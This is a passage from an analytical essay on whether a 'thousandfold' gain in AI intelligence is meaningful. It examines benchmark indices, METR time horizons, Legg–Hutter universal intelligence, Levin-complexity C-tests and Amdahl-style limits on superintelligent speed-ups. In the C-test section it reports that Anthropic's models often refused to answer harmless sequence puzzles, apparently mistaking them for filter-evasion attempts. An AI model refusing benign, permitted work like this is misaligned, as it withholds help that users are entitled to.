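People can also compare rates of progress on the index, since a rate is a difference divided by a time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), a November 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That factor of two would be the same if the index used a different zero or unit. Outsiders can check little of the evidence for this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

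Even the differences between index scores depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes. On a benchmark with an α of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the benchmark scores just as well but give steps of different sizes. He considers this a minor problem for the broad trend, because the models' ranking alone correlates at about 0.97 with their index scores.

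Lewis worries more that testers design benchmarks around the models they expect. If progress slowed while new benchmarks began to separate models more finely, scores on each new benchmark would still climb quickly. The slowdown would show up in the fit only under the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve. This problem affects claims that progress has doubled more than it affects claims that one model is ahead of another.

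### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. This measure is in minutes, so it has a true zero.

To time a task, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

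An AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits the curve

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a - b \log_2 t$$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. Every doubling of the task's length lowers the logarithm of the odds by *b*. The chance is 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power *a/b* minutes.

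The horizon measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it, not by how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in the study are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer with no background could finish in two hours. An employee who knew the code might need much less time.

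### A thousand times as long

A thousandfold rise in the time horizon is almost exactly ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. How long that takes depends on which doubling time continues. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest figure, about 3.6 months, from METR's November 2026 update.

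| Source and period | Doubling time | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 2.4 years |
| Faisal, on METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 3.0 years |
| Common estimate from mid-2026 | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 5.4 years |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 5.8 years |

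A thousandfold rise in time horizon has already happened once. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is 1,440 times as long. People who used both models know roughly what this gain was like. Claude Opus 4.6 could do a long programming job that GPT-3.5 could not begin, but few would call it 1,440 times as intelligent.

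A second thousandfold rise would be hard even to describe. Faisal reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A thousand 40-hour weeks is 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of one person's work. Such a task can't be a collection of small jobs, since METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new fault. Nobody could hire people to do a twenty-year task of this kind and time them, let alone hire enough of them to calculate an average.

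The measurements were already unreliable at time horizons of a few hours. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, so its horizon could be anywhere from 600 to 7,900 times that of GPT-3.5. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and more often had to estimate how long the long ones would take humans. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low.

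In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced much longer tasks. The working week reported for Astra therefore comes from a different set of tasks than the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and a ratio between the two figures reflects both the models' progress and the change in tasks.

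### Do equal factors mean equal gains?

On a scale with a true zero, two scores can be compared by subtraction or by division. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve. Subtraction gives a gain of about seven hours, which Lewis notes is larger than all earlier progress combined. Division gives a factor of 2.4, a little more than one doubling. The second description seems far more sensible, but that is a judgement about which steps in ability are equal, and it can't be derived from the measured times.

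METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this by estimating the relation from the data. Their estimate was close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

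The difficulty of a thousandfold increase in task length also depends on where it starts. An increase from 30 seconds to about 8 hours crosses the flat stretch, so part of it takes little improvement in ability. An increase from 30 minutes to 500 hours, or about three months of work, starts beyond that stretch. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect much longer tasks to follow a straight line, and there could be other flat or steep stretches ahead.

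Their reanalysis also raises a doubt about what METR's graph measures. They estimated each AI system's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be closer to ability scores labelled in minutes. Such scores are on an interval scale, like Elo ratings, so a thousandfold rise in minutes would correspond to adding a fixed amount to the score.

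The ECI supports this reading. Ho and colleagues found that

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

fits METR's earlier results well, with *C* as the capability score. A thousandfold rise in the horizon is then a gain of 1.87 units, or about 43 points on the published index. For GPT-4 the formula gives just under 4 minutes, close to METR's own figure. For Astra, nine months after the formula appeared, it gives about 46 hours, and the reported result is a working week. The straight line on Epoch AI's graph and the steep curve on METR's are therefore much the same data on two scales. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because, as Lewis argues, the two measures could share the same distortions.

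### The choice of tasks

METR's tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. One system's horizons on two kinds of work could therefore differ as much as the horizons of GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.6 do on METR's tasks.

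Figures from inside OpenAI show a gap of this sort. The company's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A line through the log odds of the two October rates crosses 50% at a little over two hours, compared with a working week for Astra on METR's tasks. That is a factor of nearly 20, or more than four doublings, though two points are very little to draw a line through. The success rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% on those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models.

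In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If real horizons were always a twentieth of METR's, they would still rise a thousandfold in the same number of years. Slower growth would delay that rise. But four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and the research tasks inside OpenAI may themselves change as agents take over the easier ones.

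METR's November update also includes tasks that software can't grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a model's success rate on such work is zero, it has no 50% time horizon there, so a thousandfold increase in that horizon is undefined.

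### Reliability

A success rate of one in two would be unacceptable in most jobs, and horizons shrink quickly when the required rate rises. Ord examined the difference in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an AI system has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive substance decays. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

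$$p = 2^{-t/H}$$

With a horizon of 40 hours, the system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes. A thousandfold rise in the horizon would raise its success rate on 40-hour tasks from 50% to 99.93%.

METR reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates but not at 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, when the 50% horizon grows a thousandfold, the others will also grow about a thousandfold, even though their lengths in minutes differ greatly.

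The half-life model is too simple because it treats failures as random, whereas an AI system often gets the same result every time it attempts a task. METR looked at GPT-5's attempts at tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In Nguyen and Fithian's data, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Much of the growth in horizons must therefore come from systems learning to do kinds of task they always failed before, not only from fewer random failures.

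### When the factor becomes infinite

METR has also tried a scale in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI and human workers achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. METR tested the scale on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed. Six AI models had estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300.

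Dollars have a true zero, but a score of zero on this scale is a poor baseline for a ratio. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizon was $0, and any later model with a positive horizon is infinitely better by comparison. Both models had started from a program that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. On an easier job, they might have been worth their cost, and the factor would have been finite.

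Ratios can also become infinite at the top of a scale. Ord likens METR's time horizon to what engineers call the mean time between failures, the average time a system goes between mistakes. Suppose a system makes errors on 4% of its tasks, and the rate falls by one percentage point a month. It averages 25 tasks per error at first, then 33, 50 and 100. The next month it makes no errors and the number becomes infinite, although accuracy rose by the same one percentage point every month. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way of measuring and disappears on another scale.

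METR's horizon could likewise become infinite if a system were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, whatever their length. In practice, METR would run out of long tasks, and of people to time them, well before that. A system with an infinite horizon might still be unable to keep learning on the job, learn from a few examples or come up with original ideas. Another system could also be far better than it at the tested skills, solving much harder problems with much less computation.

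## Can a unit of intelligence be defined mathematically?

IQ points, benchmark percentages and time horizons all depend on the people who took the tests or chose the tasks. A mathematical definition might avoid this. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted one because some machines could perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and because a score like IQ is relative to a group, which would keep changing as new machines were added.

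### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter start from the informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and make each part exact. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, but the total from any environment cannot exceed 1. In one of their examples, the agent can move up or down, and it receives a reward only when its move differs from the previous one. An agent that remembers its last move can learn to collect nearly all the available reward.

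There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. The complexity of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves. An agent's universal intelligence is then

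$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and *K*(μ) is the complexity of μ. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

The weights are meant to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits both the rule "add 2" and a fourth-degree polynomial whose next value is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter think this preference for the simpler rule is part of intelligence. Their weights therefore have a justification that does not depend on human tastes, unlike the weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call arbitrary.

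The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic learning program that keeps track of which actions have led to rewards scores higher than either. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

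A thousandfold gain is usually impossible on this scale. The weights add up to at most 1, and the reward in each environment is at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. If a system already scores above 0.001, no agent can score a thousand times as much. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores one half. With that choice, even AIXI would be less than twice as intelligent as the random agent.

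As with percentages on a benchmark, a forecaster could measure the shortfall instead, because the gap between a system's score and the best possible score could shrink a thousandfold. But nobody can compute either score exactly, because there is no general way to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but they suggest that people might not do much better than some machine learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

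The score also hardly depends on complex environments. Suppose the shortest program for one environment is 5 bits long and the shortest for another is 15 bits. The first has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so collecting all the reward in the complex environment adds about as much to the score as collecting 0.1% of the reward in the simple one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the simpler ones. The exact cutoff depends on how one measures complexity, but some cutoff must exist because the weights have a finite sum. Giving complex environments so little weight is reasonable for Deep Blue, which should not get a high score for a single skill. But medicine and engineering also take place in complex environments, and a system could become far better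 at both with almost no change in its universal intelligence.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which in the theory is the reference machine that runs the program. Any universal machine can simulate any other by running a fixed interpreter, so changing machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. The weights in the formula are powers of two, so a change of 10 bits can multiply or divide a weight by about a thousand, though for many other purposes a fixed number of bits doesn't matter. Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent systems, as long as the reference machine was simple.

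Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of reference machine can have an arbitrarily large effect on an agent's measured intelligence. In one of their examples, the agent's first action brings either full reward forever or none at all. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. By this measure, any agent in the first group is more than 999 times as intelligent as any agent in the second because of a single action.

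Similar constructions can put AIXI near the bottom of the scale and any agent that a computer can run, even an agent that does nothing, near the top.

Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. A rule could allow only machines that can imitate an ordinary one with a short interpreter. That would still allow the rigged machine above, because dividing the weight of the other environments by a thousand adds only about 10 bits to the interpreter. A stricter rule could also require that the ordinary machine can imitate the others with a short interpreter, but somebody must still choose the ordinary machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find the simplest machines by measuring how easily each one can imitate the others, and found that his method had no solution.

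The ranking may be fairly stable in practice, since Legg and Hutter found that the order of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Ratios between scores can change much more easily, because 10 bits are enough to create or remove a factor of a thousand.

### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a simpler measure in 2008. It requires only a list of possible outcomes and an order of preference among them. One finds the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, and converts that share to bits:

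$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2(\text{share of outcomes at least as good})$$

A system that achieves a one-in-a-thousand outcome has about 10 bits of optimisation power, and one that achieves a one-in-a-million outcome has about 20. The second system is twice as powerful measured in bits, but a thousand times as powerful measured by the rarity of its outcome. If a forecaster means a thousandfold increase in bits, a system that starts at 10 bits would have to reach 10,000, which corresponds to an outcome with a probability of one in a number more than 3,000 digits long.

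The number of bits depends as much on the problem as on the system. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion (4.3 × 10¹⁹) positions, so solving it takes about 65 bits. A child who follows printed instructions gets 65 bits, and so does a robot that solves the cube in under a second. Neither can get more, because no position is better than the solved one. Yudkowsky's answer was to define intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, which means comparing the bits with the resources used. That requires deciding which resources to count and how to combine the domains.

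### Levels beyond the real numbers

All these measures assume that a system's intelligence is a real number. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, questions this with a thought experiment. A master agent spends eternity designing other agents. Each is significantly more intelligent than the one before, but the master keeps them all less intelligent than itself. If intelligence is a real number and "significantly more" means at least one point more, this is impossible, because adding one point often enough will exceed any number. Alexander sees no reason why it should be impossible, at least for idealised agents. The impossibility comes from the properties of real numbers rather than from anything about intelligence.

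Shrinking the steps would avoid the problem, so that the agents score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the master scores 1. But equally significant improvements would then add less and less to the score, and the scale would show only the order of the agents.

Alexander instead uses ordinal numbers, which continue past the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω (omega), the first number larger than all of them, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω · 2, ω² and much larger ones. He represents these numbers by computer programs. A program that ends without printing anything stands for 0, a program that prints that program stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that forever prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on stands for ω. Getting past each infinite series takes a new idea, and Alexander conjectures that each such idea requires strictly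 more intelligence than those before it. An agent's level is the limit of the ordinals for which it would recognise programs like these, given unlimited time.

Ratios do not work on this scale, because the result of multiplying ordinals depends on the order of the factors. An endless row of blocks, each 1,000 long, has the same length as ω, while 1,000 copies of ω in a row are much longer, so "a thousand times ω" has two different answers. An agent at level ω + 1 is more intelligent than an agent at level ω, but no fraction expresses how many times more.

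Alexander's scale cannot measure existing AI systems, because his agents never believe anything false and only list what they know, forever, in what he compares to an empty room. His thought experiment also needs infinitely many agents, and real numbers can represent the order of any finite group of systems. So Alexander has not shown that a thousandfold gain is meaningless for real machines.

### Levin complexity

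Hernández-Orallo's *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a mathematical measure that can be used on real systems. His test, C-test ONE, has AI models continue sequences and measures each model's ability in bits, on what he claims is a ratio scale. The test builds on the C-test, which he and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. Writing a rule and working out its results is usually easier than guessing the rule from the results, so a fairly weak examiner can set problems that no existing system can solve.

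The difficulty of a problem is its Levin complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. If a program *p* has a length of ℓ(*p*) bits, solves the problem *x* and takes τ(*p*) steps to do so, the Levin complexity is

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \left\{ \ell(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) \right\}$$

Levin complexity is the smallest value of ℓ + log₂ τ among all programs that solve the problem, where ℓ is the program's length in bits and τ is the number of steps it runs. The formula comes from a blind search that tries every program, starting with short programs and small amounts of running time and gradually raising both limits. This search finds a solution in at most 2^ℓ × τ steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ τ. For example, if the best program is 20 bits long and runs for 1,000 steps, the Levin complexity is about 30 bits and the search takes up to about a billion steps. Unlike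 Kolmogorov complexity, Levin complexity can be computed, because it counts running time, which limits how long each program has to be run.

The original C-test used a minimal computer with no knowledge as its reference machine. On such a machine, a list of the kings and queens of England would be extremely complex. Hernández-Orallo instead uses a language model, and the programs are English instructions that the model carries out. An instruction's size in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to its words after seeing the sequence. An instruction with a probability of one in a thousand counts as about 10 bits. The running time is the number of tokens the model produces, including its reasoning. If the model can continue the sequence without any instruction, only the running time counts, and the difficulty is usually between 8 and 13 bits.

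Hernández-Orallo used three small models as reference machines: Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning, which each have 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion. His main results come from Qwen3-14B.

### How the C-test makes and certifies its items

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the rules and checked them. For one item, it started from the months of the year and wrote a rule that takes each month in order, spells it backwards, keeps the first three letters and adds its position in the sequence. The sequence begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. Gemini then applied the rule several times, and the item passed this stage because the results agreed.

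The next stage looks for rival rules that produce the same opening terms but then continue differently. One rival for the months used the whole reversed name when a month had fewer than five letters. A rival blocks the item if it is at most about 20 bits more complex than the simplest correct rule, since adding an arbitrary exception to a rule takes roughly that many bits. The test then shows more terms and checks again. For the months, five terms were enough.

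Finally, the reference machine has to continue the sequence itself, usually for 20 terms, with the help of some instruction. Without help, Qwen3-14B treated the letters as numbers and failed. With the hint "nth month" it got four terms right, and with "Month names reversed" it got all 20. The second hint accounts for 39.5 bits, and the 1,792 tokens of running time add 10.8, for a difficulty of 50.3 bits.

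This is an upper limit, because a hint with fewer bits might also have worked. "Months reversed" takes 1.5 fewer bits, and Hernández-Orallo thinks it quite possibly would have worked, but the procedure did not include it.

Of the 151 rules that Gemini wrote, 107 gave consistent results, 71 of those had no close rival, and Qwen3-14B certified 51. Twelve AI models were then given the opening terms of each item and had three attempts to give the next five, all of which had to be correct. Hernández-Orallo describes four items in detail.

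| Rule behind the sequence | Difficulty in bits | Correct attempts out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, in turn | 41.8 | 14 |
| Reversed months, shortened and numbered | 50.3 | 21 |
| Two series of doubling numbers, merged and written as chemical elements | 200.7 | 6 |
| Snooker colours, each with a number from six steps of arithmetic | 302.9 | 0 |

Across the 51 items, the correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67). A model's ability is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results crosses 50% success. Ten of the twelve models also have ECI scores, and their abilities correlated with those scores at +0.76.

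These are good results for a test with so few items, but neither correlation bears on the claim of a ratio scale. Both are rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the items or models and would stay the same if every number of bits were squared. The theory also may not fully account for the results. Counting the characters in Gemini's original rule requires no reference machine, yet that count had a correlation of −0.68 with success on the same items. With Phi-4-reasoning as the reference machine, though, the measure had a much stronger correlation with success than character counts did, at −0.72 against −0.36.

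The running time adds almost nothing to the predictions so far, because a logarithm grows slowly. Even a million tokens would add only 20 bits. Hernández-Orallo keeps running time in the formula because the theory requires it and because it could matter more for longer tasks.

The results are least certain for the strongest models. Only ten certified items were harder than 190 bits, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the most able of the twelve models, solved two of them on most attempts. Anthropic's models often refused to answer, possibly because the strange strings looked like attempts to get around their safety filters. Hernández-Orallo therefore let a substitute model answer the refused requests, and he estimates that the substitute gave about two-fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1.

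### Ten more bits or a thousand times the bits

Hernández-Orallo's fitted curves put GPT-5.6 Sol at about 160 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, at about 76, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol about twice as able. But the same scores, 84 bits apart, also mean that a blind search would take more than 10²⁵ times as long to solve a problem at GPT-5.6 Sol's level as one at Flash-Lite's level.

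The same ambiguity affects every forecast of a thousandfold gain. Starting from GPT-5.6 Sol's 160 bits, the possible readings are as follows.

| Gain | New ability in bits | Increase in search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 more bits | 170 | about a thousandfold |
| Twice the bits | 320 | about 10⁴⁸-fold |
| A thousand times the bits | 160,000 | a factor with more than 48,000 digits |

The rule for the snooker item has about 70 words and takes 290 bits, or roughly 4 bits a word. At that rate, 10 more bits would add two or three words to the rule. A model that gained this much could solve slightly harder puzzles, but few users would notice. A rule of 160,000 bits would have nearly 40,000 words, about the length of a short novel, and the model would have to work out all of it from the rule's results. Nobody knows how to write and check such a puzzle, let alone what else a system that solved it could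 do.

The search figures describe a hypothetical blind search, and no AI model works this way. A search of 2¹⁶⁰ steps is far beyond any computer, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solves about half of the problems at that level with at most 16,000 tokens. A thousandfold increase in search therefore differs from a thousandfold increase in computing power. Hernández-Orallo suggests that later work could compare ability with the logarithm of the computation used for training and answering.

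### Does the scale have a true zero?

If bits of ability form a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should change only the unit, like converting from kelvin to Rankine, which also starts at absolute zero. A model with twice the ability of another on one machine should have twice its ability on every machine. Hernández-Orallo checked this with his three reference machines. The twelve models' abilities correlated at 0.985 or higher between machines. When he fitted a straight line to each pair of machines, the intercepts were only 7, 1 and 3 bits from zero, within the margin of error.

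The abilities were about 1.46 times as high with Qwen3-8B as with Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine needs more bits to describe the same items. With Phi-4-reasoning, the abilities were about the same as with Qwen3-14B.

This is better evidence for a ratio scale than any of the usual AI benchmarks can provide, but it is still weak. Two of the twelve models have abilities near zero on every machine, which keeps the lines close to the origin. Without them, the lines are still compatible with a common zero, but with wider margins of error. Hernández-Orallo describes the result as just an empirical check on the possibility of a ratio scale, and notes that it was not one of the paper's research questions.

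The agreement also holds only for averages over many items. The item with the reversed months has a difficulty of 50.3 bits with Qwen3-14B, 113.5 with Qwen3-8B and 127.7 with Phi-4-reasoning, because Qwen3-14B needed only a three-word hint while the other two machines needed the full rule.

If the factor of 1.46 is right, only one of the two readings of "a thousand times" depends on the reference machine. A thousandfold increase in bits on one machine is also a thousandfold increase on the other. The reading that depends on the machine is a thousandfold increase in search, which is more modest and easier to imagine. A gain of 10 bits with Qwen3-14B becomes 14.6 bits with Qwen3-8B, so the same improvement is a thousandfold increase in search on the first machine and a 25,000-fold increase on the second.

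The zero also depends on what counts as one step of running time. Hernández-Orallo counts each token as a step. For a model with 14 billion parameters, producing one token takes about 28 billion arithmetic operations. Counting those operations instead would add about 35 bits to the difficulty of every item, and therefore to every ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability would be about 195 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's about 111, so the ratio between them would fall from 2.1 to 1.8. Tokens are a natural choice for language models, but for now the zero is partly a convention. If abilities turn out to be proportional across many more machines when time is counted in tokens, that would be a good reason to keep them.

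### What continuing a sequence leaves out

Hernández-Orallo lists the restriction to sequences as a limitation and suggests small games as a next step. The test also relies on English and mostly Western culture. Some items depend on knowing a single fact. In the Michelin stars item, the opening terms show four of the five basic tastes, and when the stronger models got it wrong, it was mostly because they left out umami and returned to sweet. Other items are hard mainly because the rule is long and arbitrary, like the six steps of arithmetic attached to the snooker colours. The ability to work out such rules probably helps with science, but laws of nature are usually less arbitrary.

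Legg and Hutter's environments respond to what the agent does, so an agent has to explore, plan ahead and sometimes give up a small reward now for a larger one later. The C-test provides all the evidence at the start, so a model never has to decide which experiment to run, notice that it needs more information, or recover from a mistake it made a week earlier.

The check for rival rules also ensures that each item has one correct continuation. Much valuable work, such as drafting a law, designing a bridge or persuading a customer, has many good answers and no rule for picking the best. A model could gain a thousandfold on the C-test, by either reading, without improving at these tasks.

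## What could a system do with a thousandfold gain?

Since no scale of intelligence is settled, a forecaster could describe what the system would be able to do instead of giving a number. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, which are a starting point. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

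*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, compares improving intelligence with improving at baking. A better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. "A thousand times" has an obvious meaning for speed and quantity, but a less obvious one for quality.

### A thousand times as fast

A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a person's does a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year, and a year of thinking in under nine hours. The rest of the world doesn't speed up, so a one-minute wait for a reply takes almost 17 hours of the fast mind's time, and a one-day experiment takes nearly three years.

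Suppose a drug project takes ten years, and one of those years goes on waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover. The other nine years are thinking, and at a thousand times the speed they shrink to about three days. The project still takes a year and three days, so it goes 9.9 times as fast. In general, if a share *s* of a project cannot go any faster and the rest goes *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

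$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{k}}$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the project that cannot go faster | Speed-up if the rest goes 1,000 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0% | 1,000 | no limit |

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives everyday examples of how the slowest part of a process limits the rest. An assembly line worker can't work faster than the line moves, and a customer support agent can't talk faster than the customer. In AI research, even a brilliant researcher has to wait for computers to train the next model.

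The limit is less strict if more of the fast work can partly make up for a shortage of the slow work. A laboratory that can run only a few experiments, for example, can think harder about which ones to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works this out for research in which AI can do a share α of the tasks and people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed

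$$\overline{R}(\alpha) = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where *L* is the capacity of the human researchers on their own. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is close to 0, the limit is 10 times the human capacity, because the most that people can do is move to the remaining tenth of the tasks. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times. It reaches a thousand when σ is two-thirds. Two forecasters who agree about everything the AI can do may therefore still disagree a hundredfold about the result.

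### A thousand copies

A developer with one AI researcher can run a thousand copies of it, given enough computers. How much this helps depends on whether the work can be divided. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once are only a little quicker than one.

For research, many economists use an equation by Charles Jones, which Ord also discusses:

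$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, the dotted *A* is the rate at which it improves, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work or spend time on coordination, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. The other exponent, β, represents "fishing out", meaning that ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

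A thousand times as many researchers make progress 1,000 to the power λ times as fast.

| λ | Progress with 1,000 times the researchers | Researchers needed for 1,000 times the progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 178 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | a million times |
| 0.25 | 5.6 times | a trillion times |

Ord does not give λ a value, and it is hard to estimate. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted the entries in four lists of significant advances. Between 1800 and 2000, the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor. If a thousand times as many scientists make the same number of advances a year, λ seems to be close to zero. The commenter blames the way research is organised, because researchers in a field can read only so many papers, however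 many their colleagues write.

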